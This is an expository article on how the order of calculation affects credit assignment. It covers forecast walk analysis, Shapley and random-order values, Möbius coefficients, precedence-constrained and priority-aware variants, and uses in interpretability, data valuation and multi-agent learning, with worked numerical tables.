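# Order and Path Dependence in Credit Assignment: Attribution, Circuits, Rewards and Teams of Agents

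## Why the order of a calculation changes who gets the credit

Credit assignment is the task of dividing a result among the parts of a system that produced it. The parts may be the inputs to a model, the components of a neural network, the steps of a task or the members of a team, and the result is usually one number, such as a prediction, a score or a profit. If the parts work independently, each gets credit for the amount it adds. But when the effect of one part depends on another, that amount changes with which part we count first, so two careful people can start from the same facts and divide the credit differently.

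*The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006; first published in 1974) illustrates the difference between independent and interacting causes with two men building a wall. If both men lay bricks, the number each lays is a fair measure of his contribution. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be absurd. Lewontin, a geneticist, concluded that when causes interact, nobody can divide a single event into separate amounts due to each cause.

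Banks forecast their credit losses at regular intervals and routinely need to explain why a forecast differs from the previous one. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, describe the usual method, which practitioners call walk analysis. The loan portfolio, the economic scenario, the models and managers' manual adjustments may all change between two forecasts. An analyst starts from the old inputs and replaces them one at a time with their new values, rerunning the forecast and recording the change after each replacement.

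A loss forecast might multiply just two inputs, the loan balance and the loss rate. Between two runs, the balance rises from $100 million to $120 million and the loss rate from 2% to 3%, so forecast losses rise from $2.0 million to $3.6 million. The analyst can get from the old forecast to the new one in two ways (figures in millions of dollars).

| Order of replacement | Credit to the balance | Credit to the loss rate | Total |
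|---|---|---|---|
| Balance, then loss rate | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Loss rate, then balance | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

The loss rate accounts for 75% of the increase in the upper row and 62.5% in the lower one. The loans, the economy and the arithmetic are the same in both.

### Definitions

The balance and the loss rate are the *parts* of this system. A *value function* v(S) gives the number the system produces when only the parts in the set S are present or active. The *baseline* is the state that stands for an absent part, such as a zero, a mean or the value from another input. Here the baseline is the old run, so v(none) = 2.0, v(balance) = 2.4, v(loss rate) = 3.0 and v(both) = 3.6. The values 2.4 and 3.0 come from hybrid runs, which mix old and new inputs. Mei and Lin warn that a hybrid run may be impossible or meaningless, for instance when a new model version needs a data format that the old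 portfolio file lacks. They advise merging such inputs into one part or arranging them in a justified hierarchy.

An *ordering* is a sequence in which the analyst switches the parts from baseline to actual, one at a time. A part's *marginal contribution* is the change in v when the analyst switches that part and leaves the others as they are. The *first-in effect* is a part's marginal contribution when every other part is still at baseline (0.4 for the balance). The *last-in effect*, also called leave-one-out, is its marginal contribution when every other part has already been switched (0.6 for the balance).

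The contributions add up to the same total in any order, because the intermediate values cancel. For two parts A and B, adding A first gives [v(A) − v(none)] + [v(both) − v(A)] = v(both) − v(none). This is called telescoping, and it works for any number of parts. A split whose credits sum exactly to the total satisfies *completeness*. Every ordering produces such a split, so checking that the credits add up can't show whether a different order would have changed them.

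What moves between the rows of the bank's table is the *interaction*. For two parts it is

v(both) − v(first) − v(second) + v(none),

which is zero when their effects add. For the bank it is 3.6 − 2.4 − 3.0 + 2.0 = 0.2. This is also the last-in effect of either part minus its first-in effect. Whichever part the analyst adds last therefore receives the whole interaction, and changing the order hands it to the other part.

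Measuring every part from the same starting point avoids ordering but sacrifices completeness. The bank's first-in effects sum to 1.4 and its last-in effects to 1.8, while the gap to explain is 1.6. *Estimating Treatment Effects Through Intermediate-Event Pathways with Multi-State Data* (2026) reports the same mismatch in medical statistics, where a treatment changes the rates at which patients move between states of health. The effects of the individual rates do not add up to the treatment's total effect, whether the analyst holds the other rates at control-group or treated-group levels.

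### AND, OR and XOR

The interaction in the bank example is small. Three two-part systems, all with v(none) = 0, show how far the shares can move.

An AND system produces something only when both parts are present, like a safe that needs two keys, so v(A) = 0, v(B) = 0 and v(both) = 1.

| AND | Credit to A | Credit to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B, then A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
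| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

In an AND system, each part has a first-in effect of 0 and a last-in effect of 1. As the number of parts grows, the sum of the last-in effects exceeds the system's output by more. In *The Shapley Value*, a set of course slides, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham consider a group of n members that earns 1 only if every member takes part. Each member has a last-in effect of 1, so paying everyone that amount would cost n for a result worth 1.

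In an OR system, either part is enough by itself, and adding the other changes nothing. Two smoke detectors in one room are an example, with v(A) = 1, v(B) = 1 and v(both) = 1.

| OR | Credit to A | Credit to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B, then A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Here the first-in effect is 1 and the last-in effect is 0, so someone who tests the system by removing one part at a time will conclude that neither part does anything. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) discuss such a case in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Some of its components, called backup name mover heads, have little measured effect while the main name mover heads work, but take over when a researcher disables the main ones. Their analysis also uses the four-term interaction formula above, with a component and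 the rest of the network as the two parts.

In an XOR system, such as two switches on one staircase lamp, either part alone produces the result but the two together cancel it, so v(A) = 1, v(B) = 1 and v(both) = 0.

| XOR | Credit to A | Credit to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| B, then A | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first-in effect of each part is 1 and the last-in effect −1.

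The tables for AND and OR contain the same two rows in opposite order, so averaging the rows with equal weight gives the same result for both. The comparison also includes two simpler systems, one in which each part independently adds 1/2 and one that does nothing.

| System | First-in effect | Last-in effect | Interaction | Average credit per part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
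| OR | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1/2 |
| Independent halves | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| XOR | 1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Inert | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who sees only the last column cannot tell AND from OR, or XOR from a system that does nothing. The difference matters when that person acts on the credits. Three systems give each part a credit of 1/2, but removing one part destroys the whole result under AND, half of it under independent halves, and none of it under OR. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) makes the general point that credits for individual features cannot show whether the features reinforce or duplicate one another. Lewontin had a similar complaint about the analysis of variance, which can give the same result for quite different causal arrangements.

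First-in and last-in effects together distinguish AND from OR, but each alone detects only one of them. This problem arises in research on circuits, the subnetworks that carry out particular behaviours. According to *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), corrupting parts of an intact network (noising) recovers a complete AND gate but not a complete OR gate, and restoring parts of a corrupted network (denoising) does the reverse.

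All these numbers also depend on the baseline. The documentation for SHAP, a software package for explaining model outputs, uses the same three systems with a different baseline, in which an absent input stands for its average over a data set where all four combinations of the two inputs are equally common. With both inputs switched on, each part's credit becomes 0.375 for AND, 0.125 for OR and −0.25 for XOR. The credits for AND and OR now differ, but only because their average outputs are 0.25 and 0.75, which leaves 0.75 and 0.25 to explain. Two independent parts worth 0.375 each would still get the same credits as the parts of AND. For XOR, the first-in effect falls from 1 to 0, because the position of one switch gives no information about the lamp when the other switch is equally likely to be up or down.

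### The Shapley value

The average in each table is the two-part case of the *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a group of players. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". For a system of n parts, the credit to part i is

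φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of parts in S. The second bracket is a marginal contribution. The fraction in front is the share of all n! orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i: they can stand in |S|! different sequences, and the parts that come after i in (n − |S| − 1)! sequences. With two parts both weights are 1/2, as in the tables.

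Grouping the orderings by set saves a lot of computation. Ten inputs have 3,628,800 orderings but only 1,024 subsets, and a bank that already has its old and new forecasts needs 1,022 more runs. That is still a lot if one run takes hours, and the number of subsets doubles with each added input.

Shapley proved that only one rule satisfies the following four axioms, which Stern and Tettenhorst (2017), in *Hodge Decomposition and the Shapley Value of a Cooperative Game*, set out in modern form:

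- Completeness, which game theorists call efficiency: the credits sum to v(all) − v(none).
- Null player: a part that adds nothing to any set of other parts receives nothing.
- Symmetry: two parts that add the same amount to every set of the others receive equal credit.
- Linearity: if one value function is a weighted sum of two others, its credits are the same weighted sum of theirs.

Completeness and symmetry are enough to determine the credits in the AND, OR and XOR tables. The two parts are interchangeable, so they must share the total equally, and the total is 1 for AND, 1 for OR and 0 for XOR. Any rule with both properties therefore gives AND and OR the same credits, whether or not it averages over orderings. Linearity connects this to the failure on XOR. Subtracting the AND value function from the OR one leaves 1 for either part alone and 0 for both together, which is XOR. Since AND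 and OR have equal credits, a linear rule must give both parts of XOR zero credit.

Papers disagree about how much the axioms justify. Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, adopt the Shapley value because replacing causal mechanisms one by one would otherwise make their attribution arbitrary. *Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory* (2012) calls the average over all orders reasonable when the agents have no natural order, but in many systems they do have one. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, are more sceptical, pointing out that the axioms govern only how one combines the values of v and do not establish whether v was a sensible thing to measure. Of the four axioms, they consider completeness the critical one for explaining models. Completeness does not single out the Shapley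 value, because any set of probabilities on the orderings gives a complete split, called a *random-order value*. The Shapley value's equal weights therefore need a separate justification.

### Sharing out the interactions

There is a second way to write the Shapley value, without orderings, and it shows what the average does with an interaction. For every group G of parts, the *Möbius coefficient* (or Harsanyi dividend) is

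θ(G) = Σ (−1)^(|G| − |H|) v(H), summed over all subsets H of G, including the empty set and G itself.

*Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) explains it as what the members of G create together and no smaller group among them creates. For a single part it is the first-in effect, and for a pair it is the interaction. The value of any set is the sum of the coefficients of all the groups inside it. The Shapley value divides each coefficient equally among the members of its group:

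φ(i) = Σ θ(G) / |G|, summed over all groups G that contain i.

Averaging over the orderings produces the equal division. A group's coefficient enters the running total only when the group is complete, so all of it goes to whichever member the analyst adds last. When all orderings have equal weight, each member of a group G comes last equally often, so it receives 1/|G| of the coefficient on average.

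| System | θ(A) | θ(B) | θ(A, B) | Credit to each part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 + 1/2 = 1/2 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 |
| XOR | 1 | 1 | −2 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

With AND, each part gets credit for half of the joint gain. With OR, each part gets full credit for what it could do alone, minus half of the duplication. The coefficients distinguish these cases, but adding up the coefficients for each part loses that distinction.

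With three parts, groups can overlap. Stern and Tettenhorst use the glove game as their example. One player has a left glove, two players have a right glove each, and a pair sells for 1. The left glove and either right glove form an AND system, while the right gloves are substitutes. The coefficient is 1 for each group of one left and one right glove, −1 for all three players and 0 for every other group. The owner of the left glove receives 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, and the others receive 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 each.

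Checking interactions pair by pair is not enough in such systems. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) works through a game in which players 1, 2 and 3 are worth 7, 11 and 14 alone. Players 1 and 2 together are worth 18, players 1 and 3 are worth 21, players 2 and 3 are worth 23, and all three are worth 25. Player 1 has no pairwise interaction with either of the others, since 7 + 11 = 18 and 7 + 14 = 21. Yet player 1 contributes 7 when joining first or second and only 2 when joining last, because the group of three has an interaction coefficient of −5. Adding a third of that coefficient to player 1's value alone gives 7 − 5/3 = 16/3, which matches the paper's average over the six orderings. Player 2's contribution varies more, from 4 to 11, around an average of 25/3.

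The credits are the same in every ordering exactly when the coefficients of all groups of two or more parts are zero. Stern and Tettenhorst prove an equivalent statement for what game theorists call inessential games, in which every group is worth the sum of what its members are worth alone. *A Mathematical Theory of Ranking* (2026) proves a counterpart for inputs that vary continuously, where an analyst moves from one point to another along a path instead of switching parts on. The credits are then the same along every path exactly when all the mixed second derivatives of the function are zero. A nonlinear function can meet this condition, as x² + y³ does because it is the sum of a term in x and a term in y, but xy does not.

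Whether causes interact also depends on the quantity being explained. Budhathoki and colleagues study a chain of causal mechanisms, some of which have changed. They measure the change in the joint distribution of all the variables by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, and the total splits into one term for each mechanism. Each term still weights its mechanism's change by the new distribution of that mechanism's inputs, which they concede makes the decomposition slightly less additive. The change in the distribution of a single variable at the end of the chain doesn't split this way, and replacing the mechanisms in different orders gives different answers.

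### When the total itself depends on the order

So far v(all) has been a single number. The bank's new forecast is 3.6 million whichever input the analyst replaces first, and the order exists only in the analyst's calculation. A different problem arises when the parts act in sequence and their order changes the result. If two editors revise a text in turn, the final text may depend on who went first, so there is no single v(both) to divide.

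In *Implementation and Computation of a Value for Generalized Characteristic Function Games*, Michalak, Szczepański and colleagues (2014) study games in which the value of a group depends on the order in which its members joined. In one example, several universities invite a foreign expert and share the travel costs, which depend on the route. Another example has two players. Player 1 alone is worth 1 and player 2 alone is worth 2. Together they are worth 3 if player 1 joins first and 8 if player 2 joins first.

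One can still average each player's marginal contributions over both orders, as the game theorists Andrzej Nowak and Tadeusz Radzik proposed. Player 1 adds 1 when joining first and 8 − 2 = 6 when joining second, so it receives (1 + 6)/2 = 3.5. Player 2 adds 2 when joining first and 3 − 1 = 2 when joining second, so it receives 2.

 

The two averaged credits sum to 5.5, but the pair earns either 3 or 8, depending on who joins first. If player 2 joined first and the pair earned 8, the credits fall 2.5 short of that total.

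Averaging over orders therefore has a different meaning in each case. For the bank, it is a way to split a result that everyone agrees on. For the two players, it gives what each could expect to add if the order were random, which is useful before the event but misleading as an account of what happened. A simple test is whether the parts would have produced the same final result in another order. If so, only the split depends on order. If not, the order is one of the causes of the result, and the value function has to record it.

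### Four practices that face the problem

In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue that methods for crediting input features, training data and internal components share techniques and differ mainly in perspective. Rozemberczki and colleagues also list multi-agent reinforcement learning among the uses of the Shapley value. Order matters in four practices in particular.

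In input attribution, researchers divide a model's output among its inputs, such as the words of a prompt or the fields of a loan application. In circuit analysis, they replace the activations of components, or the signals along the paths between them, to find which ones carry out a behaviour. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, designers split a reward over the steps of a task and the terms of the reward formula. In multi-agent systems, they divide a team's result among its agents, while the agents learn or after they have finished a piece of work that passed from one to the next.

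## Choosing which orderings to count

An analyst who does not want to commit to one ordering can spread probability over several. Let p(π) be the probability of ordering π, where the probabilities of all the orderings sum to 1. The random-order value of part i is its expected marginal contribution,

φ(i) = Σ p(π) × [ v(parts before i, with i) − v(parts before i) ],

where the sum runs over all orderings. With all the probability on one ordering, this is the bank's walk analysis. With equal probabilities, it is the Shapley value. If the bank's analyst puts the loan balance first with probability q, the balance gets 0.4q + 0.6(1 − q) million dollars. Any figure from 0.4 to 0.6 is possible, and the loss rate takes the rest of the 1.6.

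### Weber's theorem

In 1988 the game theorist Robert Weber proved that the random-order values are exactly the rules that satisfy four axioms. Three of them, completeness, linearity and the null player axiom, are also on Shapley's list. Weber replaced Shapley's symmetry axiom with monotonicity, which says that if adding a part never lowers v, no part receives negative credit. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the four axioms.

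Linearity and the null player axiom make each part's credit a weighted sum of its marginal contributions, and monotonicity rules out negative weights. *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values* (Dehez, 2015) shows that completeness also constrains the weights across parts. If each step adds one part, then for every set S other than the empty and full sets, the total weight on steps that arrive at S must equal the total weight on steps that leave it. Otherwise v(S) would not cancel when the credits are added up. Weights that meet this condition describe a random walk that starts with no parts and adds one at a time, which gives a distribution over orderings.

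The theorem fails without monotonicity, which some accounts omit. For example, a rule for two parts could give the ordering "A, then B" a weight of 2 and "B, then A" a weight of −1. The credits still sum to the total, the rule is linear, and a part that adds nothing gets nothing. But in an AND system, A receives −1 and B receives 2, even though adding either part never lowers the output.

Adding symmetry to Weber's four axioms leaves only the Shapley value, so the argument for averaging with equal weights depends on whether symmetry is appropriate. Under symmetry, parts that are interchangeable in v must get equal credit, even if they differ in ways that v leaves out. Kalai and Samet (1987), in *On Weighted Shapley Values*, give a two-player example in which this seems wrong. The players form an AND system, so the Shapley value gives each 1/2. But one player may have to put in more effort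 or may represent many more people, and v doesn't include either fact.

The credit each part gets under equal weights also depends on how the analyst divides the system into parts. Suppose a task needs all four members of a team, three from one department and one from another. If the parts are people, each person gets 1/4 of the credit, so the larger department gets 3/4, but it gets only 1/2 if the parts are departments. Kalai and Samet prove that weighting each group by its size restores the person-by-person result in such cases. Treating the parts equally is therefore a substantive choice, and it is justified when the parts are interchangeable for the question at hand.

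### An original and its copy

A data set and an exact copy of it are each enough to train a model, and having both adds nothing, so v(1) = v(2) = v(both) = 1. This is the OR system again, and weighting all orderings equally gives the original and the copy 1/2 each. If someone makes three copies, each of the four data sets gets 1/4, so the copier gets 3/4 of the credit.

An analyst who knows which data set came first can count only the orderings that put the original before the copy. The original then gets a credit of 1 and the copy gets 0, which seems a better answer to who supplied the information.

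The same precedence has the opposite effect on an AND system. Suppose the first contributor supplies photographs and the second supplies labels, and neither is useful without the other. When the photographs come first, they get 0 credit and the labels get 1.

| System | Equal weights | First part always before the second |
|---|---|---|
| Original and copy (OR) | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 0 |
| Photographs and labels (AND) | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1 |

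The Möbius coefficients explain the reversal. Each ordering gives a group's coefficient to the member that comes last, so a random-order value divides the coefficients by the probability of coming last:

φ(i) = Σ θ(G) × P(i comes last among the members of G), summed over all groups G that contain i.

The interaction coefficient is −1 for the original and its copy, and it is assigned to the copy. For the photographs and labels it is +1, and it is assigned to the labels. Restricting the orderings determines who receives the interaction but does not remove it. A precedence rule that protects originators from duplication therefore also denies them credit for any joint gain they made possible.

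### From one ordering to many

Using a single fixed ordering requires the least computation. The bank with ten changed inputs needs nine extra runs for one ordering, compared with 1,022 for the Shapley value. A single ordering is also easy to explain, provided there is a reason for choosing it.

Even when events happen in a known order, that order may not settle which orderings to count. Dehez discusses legal cases in which several people harm a victim in sequence, and each act adds damage that could not have happened without all the earlier ones. For example, three people might each add $6,000 of damage.

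| Orderings counted | First person pays | Second pays | Third pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the acts | $6,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Reverse order | $18,000 | $0 | $0 |
| All orderings equally | $11,000 | $5,000 | $2,000 |

If a court counts the acts in the order they happened, it charges each person for the damage he or she added. If it counts them in reverse, it charges the first person for everything, because none of the damage would have occurred without the first act. A court could defend either principle, and knowing the dates of the acts does not help it choose.

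Often only part of the order is known. Faigle and Kern (1992), in *The Shapley value for cooperative games under precedence constraints*, average with equal weights over the orderings that respect a partial order, which requires some parts to come before others. If A must precede B and C can go anywhere, three of the six orderings remain: ABC, ACB and CAB. Suppose the three parts form an AND system worth 1, so the last part in each ordering gets all the credit. B comes last in two of the orderings and C in one, so A gets 0, B gets 2/3 and C gets 1/3. The Shapley value would give each part 1/3, so the constraint moves A's share to B and leaves C's unchanged.

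This rule satisfies an axiom called hierarchical strength instead of ordinary symmetry. The axiom, named by van den Brink and Dietz in *Power Measures and Solutions for Games under Precedence Constraints*, requires each member's share in an AND system to be proportional to the number of allowed orderings in which that member comes last. Hierarchical strength, completeness, linearity and the null player axiom together determine the rule.

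Kalai and Samet give each part i a positive weight λ(i) instead of requiring some parts to precede others. Their rule divides each coefficient θ(G) among the members of G in proportion to their weights. One can get the same result by drawing the last part in an ordering with probability proportional to its weight, then drawing the next-to-last from the remaining parts in the same way, and so on. In the legal example, Dehez suggests using the weights to represent degrees of negligence. Weights of 1, 2 and 3 would make the three people pay $9,000, $6,000 and $3,000.

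A larger weight only makes a part more likely to come late in the ordering, so the weights do not measure importance. If A has weight 3 and B has weight 1, A gets 3/4 of the credit in an AND system and 1/4 in an OR system. Dehez calls it an embarrassing fact that raising a player's weight can lower its payoff. This cannot happen in convex games, where a player's marginal contribution never falls as the group grows. For cost sharing, Shapley proposed a second family of rules, which Kalai and Samet show is equivalent to reversing the orderings. Under these rules, A would bear 3/4 of a cost that either player alone would incur in full. Kalai and Samet add that their axioms do not determine the weights, which have to be based on considerations such as bargaining ability or past experience.

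### Using causal knowledge

When the parts are the inputs to a predictive model, some of them may cause others. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) uses random-order values to account for this. The value function v(S) is the model's expected output given the values of the features in S. If two features determine each other exactly, they carry the same information, and symmetry requires equal credit. But if one is known to cause the other, Frye and colleagues argue that we might want to give the cause all the credit.

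One way to choose the orderings is the distal approach, which puts known causes before their effects, so a cause gets credit for everything it predicts through those effects. The proximate approach puts effects first, so a cause gets credit only for what it adds once the effects are known. Both approaches work with partial knowledge of the causes and reduce to the Shapley value when nothing is known about them.

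Frye and colleagues tried the distal approach on a neural network that used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They placed age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features. Sex had a fairly small Shapley value but the largest asymmetric value, about 3% of accuracy, because it helps predict marital status, relationship, occupation and working hours. The large asymmetric value means that sex was a good predictor of the network's output before the other features were known, but not necessarily that the network relied directly on sex more than on any other feature.

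A second experiment tested for discrimination with two synthetic sets of university admissions. In both, women applied more often to the more competitive department. In the fair set, gender affected admission only through choice of department. In the unfair set, men also benefited from referrals that did not appear in the data. The two sets had nearly the same admission rates, with 62% of men and 38% of women admitted in the fair set and 64% and 36% in the unfair one. Frye and colleagues put department before gender, so gender received credit only for what department could not explain. Gender's credit vanished in the fair set but not in the unfair one. This ordering assumes that choice of department is a legitimate influence on admission, so someone who thinks the choice itself reflects discrimination would reject it.

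The third experiment used one-second recordings of brain activity, divided into 178 time steps, to detect epileptic seizures. With the steps in chronological order, credit fell by a factor of roughly 100 after the first 25, whereas the Shapley values varied by less than a factor of ten across the whole recording. The later steps added little once the network had the early ones. But the recordings were arbitrary snapshots, and no stretch was systematically more informative than another. Reversing the order would presumably have moved the credit to the end, so the early steps seem to have received it because they came first.

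Frye and colleagues warn that incorrect causal relationships would cancel the benefits of the method, and advise users to have an expert verify those relationships. *shapr* (2025), a software package for R and Python, supports a partial causal ordering, in which features with no specified order among them form a group. It also offers causal Shapley values, a related method for which the user must state whether a hidden common cause affects the features in each group (confounding).

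### The Priority-Aware Shapley Value

Lee and colleagues combine a partial order with individual weights. For an ordering π, let S(t) be the set of its first t parts and π(t) the part in position t. Let M(t) contain the members of S(t) that do not have to precede any other member, so that any of them could have come last. The Priority-Aware Shapley Value draws each allowed ordering with probability

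p(π) ∝ Π [ λ(π(t)) × |M(t)| / Σ λ(k) ],

where the product runs over all positions t, the sum runs over the parts k in M(t), and |M(t)| is the number of parts in M(t). Orderings that violate the partial order have probability zero.

The factor |M(t)| corrects a bias toward some orderings. In the earlier example, A must precede B and C is free. If each ordering is built from the back, with equal weights on the elements that can come next, B and C are equally likely to be last. If C is last, A and B can only go in one order, so ABC has a probability of 1/2. If B is last, A and C can go in either order, so ACB and CAB have a probability of 1/4 each. The correction makes all three orderings equally likely, as in Faigle and Kern's rule.

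| Ordering | Drawn from the back, uncorrected | Corrected, equal weights | Corrected, C has weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.6 |
| A, C, B | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0.3 |
| C, A, B | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0.1 |

In a three-part AND system, tripling C's weight raises its credit from 1/3 to 0.6 and reduces B's from 2/3 to 0.4.

Lee and colleagues derive the rule in two stages. First they add an axiom called maximal support to Weber's four. Under this axiom, if an AND system includes everything that must precede its members, only members that precede no other member may receive credit. The axiom restricts the rule to allowed orderings. It also gives the labels all the credit for a labelled set of photographs, which is hard to accept if the aim is to reward the source.

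The second stage assumes that an ordering's probability is a product of one term per position. Two further axioms require the choice at each position to follow the weights, and all allowed orderings to be equally likely when the weights are equal. Only the formula above meets these conditions. Lee and colleagues chose the product form partly because it makes computation practical, and the two axioms partly because they reproduce the earlier rules. The theorem is therefore a good reason to use the formula as a common generalisation of those rules, but a weaker reason to consider it fair.

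Listing every allowed ordering is impossible for large systems, so Lee and colleagues sample them. The sampler starts from any allowed ordering, picks two neighbouring parts at random and proposes swapping them if neither has to precede the other. It accepts a swap of positions k and k + 1 with probability equal to the average weight in M(k) before the swap divided by the average after it, or always if this ratio exceeds 1. In the example where C has weight 3, moving from ABC to ACB changes M(2) from {B} to {A, C}. The average weight rises from 1 to 2, so the sampler accepts the swap half the time, which matches the probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 in the table. On a benchmark with a known answer, a few hundred sampled orderings gave a small relative error.

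Lee and colleagues tested the rule on two standard image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR10. Eight providers each contributed 100 training images, and v was the accuracy of a simple classifier. One provider owned original images, another altered them by rotation or blurring, and four used generative models to make new ones. A copier duplicated images from the first two, and a poisoner did the same but attached random wrong labels. On MNIST, Lee and colleagues judged that the ordinary Shapley value gave the copier too much credit, while equal weights over the allowed orderings could give it a negative value. Larger weights on the copier and the poisoner reduced their credit further, partly by design, since the researchers had chosen the weights to penalise those two providers. Copied images helped when few others were present, so a copier that joined early could still earn credit.

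The weights are more useful for testing stability. In what Lee and colleagues call *priority sweeping*, the analyst varies one part's weight over a wide range, holds everything else fixed and watches how its credit changes. They tried weights from 1/256 to 256 on the census data. Age, sex and race lost credit as they moved later, while native country, relationship and occupation gained it. The credit for marital status and capital losses barely changed. The large credit for sex in Frye and colleagues' experiment is therefore partly due to its early position.

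Sweeping the weights does not test the partial order. Replacing the coarse order that Frye and colleagues used with a more detailed one changed the credits noticeably. In the detailed order, for example, education precedes occupation. Lee and colleagues then added or deleted one requirement at a time. Most changes shifted the credits by less than 5%, but a few had much larger effects, and an analyst should check those first.

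### Deciding between them

The best argument for equal weights applies when we have no evidence favouring one ordering over another. In *Subjectivity in the Valuation of Games*, Weber (1979) connected methods of valuation to the players' subjective views of how coalitions form. The probabilities in a random-order value can express such a view. For example, someone who finds two identical data sets and thinks there is a 70% chance that the first is the original could credit them with 0.7 and 0.3. With no evidence either way, each would get 1/2. Equal weights also limit manipulation. In an AND system, anyone allowed to choose the ordering after seeing v can give a favourite all the credit by placing it last.

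Kalai and Samet offer another argument that does not assume symmetry. They consider groups whose members achieve nothing unless all are present, and groups in which any one member achieves as much as all of them together. In both cases, they require the members to split the group's credit the same way if they bargain over it separately. With three or more players, the Shapley value is the only complete and additive rule that meets both requirements, gives null players nothing, and gives every player positive credit when all of them matter and none does harm. Anyone who wants precedence has reason to reject the last condition, because it guarantees the copy a share on the grounds that the copy would have been useful if the original had not existed.

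The argument against weighting all orders equally is that we sometimes know which order is right. If the records show which data set is the copy, averaging over both orders ignores that information and rewards copying. A real order, such as the chronological order of the steps in a reinforcement learning episode or the sequence in which agents update their policies, can therefore be a reason for unequal weights, but an order that exists only in the analyst's spreadsheet is not. Where the order changes the total, as when the first of two advertisements has more effect, a different value function is needed, such as the one Liu, Wang and Wu (2023) define on sequences in *Data valuation*.

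If the parts have no real order, the analyst has to decide whether they are exchangeable for the purpose of the split. Two inputs to a bank's forecast may be, if nobody has a reason to treat either as the starting point. If the parts are not exchangeable, as may be the case with two departments of very different sizes, weights can represent the difference. Where there is a real order, the analyst still has to decide whether later parts should lose credit for what they duplicate and receive the credit for joint gains, because a precedence rule does both.

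Credits that divide a total do not always predict the effect of an intervention. Deleting only the original or only its copy changes nothing, yet weighting all orderings equally credits each with 1/2, and putting the original first credits it with 1. To predict the effect of deleting a part, one should measure its last-in effect directly. The same applies to a group, where the choice of orderings can also help. Frye and colleagues point out that if a set of features always comes last, its credits sum to the accuracy the model would lose without the set. They checked a version of this on the seizure data by training a separate classifier on each initial stretch of the recording. The classifiers' accuracies closely followed the running total of the chronological credits.

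## Measuring what the average leaves out

To compute an average credit, an analyst has to compute at least some of the marginal contributions behind it, and these show how much the average leaves out. The checks below range from a standard deviation, which needs no extra runs, to a full list of interactions, which may need a million runs.

### The spread and the gap

When there are too many parts to run every subset, analysts often estimate the Shapley value by permutation sampling, which averages a part's marginal contributions over randomly drawn orderings. The standard deviation of those contributions measures how much the part's effect depends on the parts before it. It is 0 for independent parts, 1/2 for each part of an AND or OR system, and 1 for XOR.

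This spread is different from the standard error of the average. Sampling more orderings shrinks the standard error towards zero, while the spread settles at a value determined by the system. A precisely estimated Shapley value can therefore summarise contributions that differ widely from one ordering to another.

The gap between a part's last-in and first-in effects is another check that takes few runs. Once v(none) and v(all) are known, measuring both effects for all n parts takes 2n more runs, or 20 for the bank with ten changed inputs. With two parts, the gap is their interaction. With more, it is the sum of the Möbius coefficients of all groups of two or more that include the part, so its sign shows whether joint gains outweigh duplication or the reverse.

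The gap is a sum, so interactions can cancel in it. Suppose an alarm sounds when at least two of three sensors detect smoke, so v is 1 for any two or three sensors and 0 otherwise.

| Position of the sensor in the ordering | Marginal contribution |
|---|---|
| First | 0 |
| Second | 1 |
| Third | 0 |
| Average | 1/3 |

Each sensor has a first-in effect of 0 and a last-in effect of 0, the same as a part that does nothing. The coefficients are 1 for each pair and −2 for all three sensors. Each sensor belongs to two pairs and the group of three, so its gap is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. The interaction shows up in the spread, which is about 0.47.

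A spread estimated from sampled orderings can miss rare events, though. In a system of ten parts, a part that contributes only when it joins one particular group of five does so in 1 of every 1,260 orderings. A few hundred samples would probably include none of those orderings, and the estimated spread would be zero.

### A game on the corners of a cube

Stern and Tettenhorst arrange the marginal contributions on a cube, so we can say exactly what the Shapley value discards. Every set of parts is a corner, and an edge joins two sets that differ by one part. Two parts give a square and three give an ordinary cube. The value function assigns a height to each corner, and an ordering is a path along the edges from the empty set to the full set.

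To study one part, we write its marginal contributions on the edges where it joins and 0 on all the others. These numbers form a flow. We can find a new set of heights whose differences match the flow on every edge if and only if the part does not interact with the others.

Stern and Tettenhorst then choose the heights that minimise the sum of squared errors over all the edges, with the empty set fixed at 0. These heights form the part's *component game*, and the height at the full set is the part's Shapley value. The component games of all the parts add up to v at every corner.

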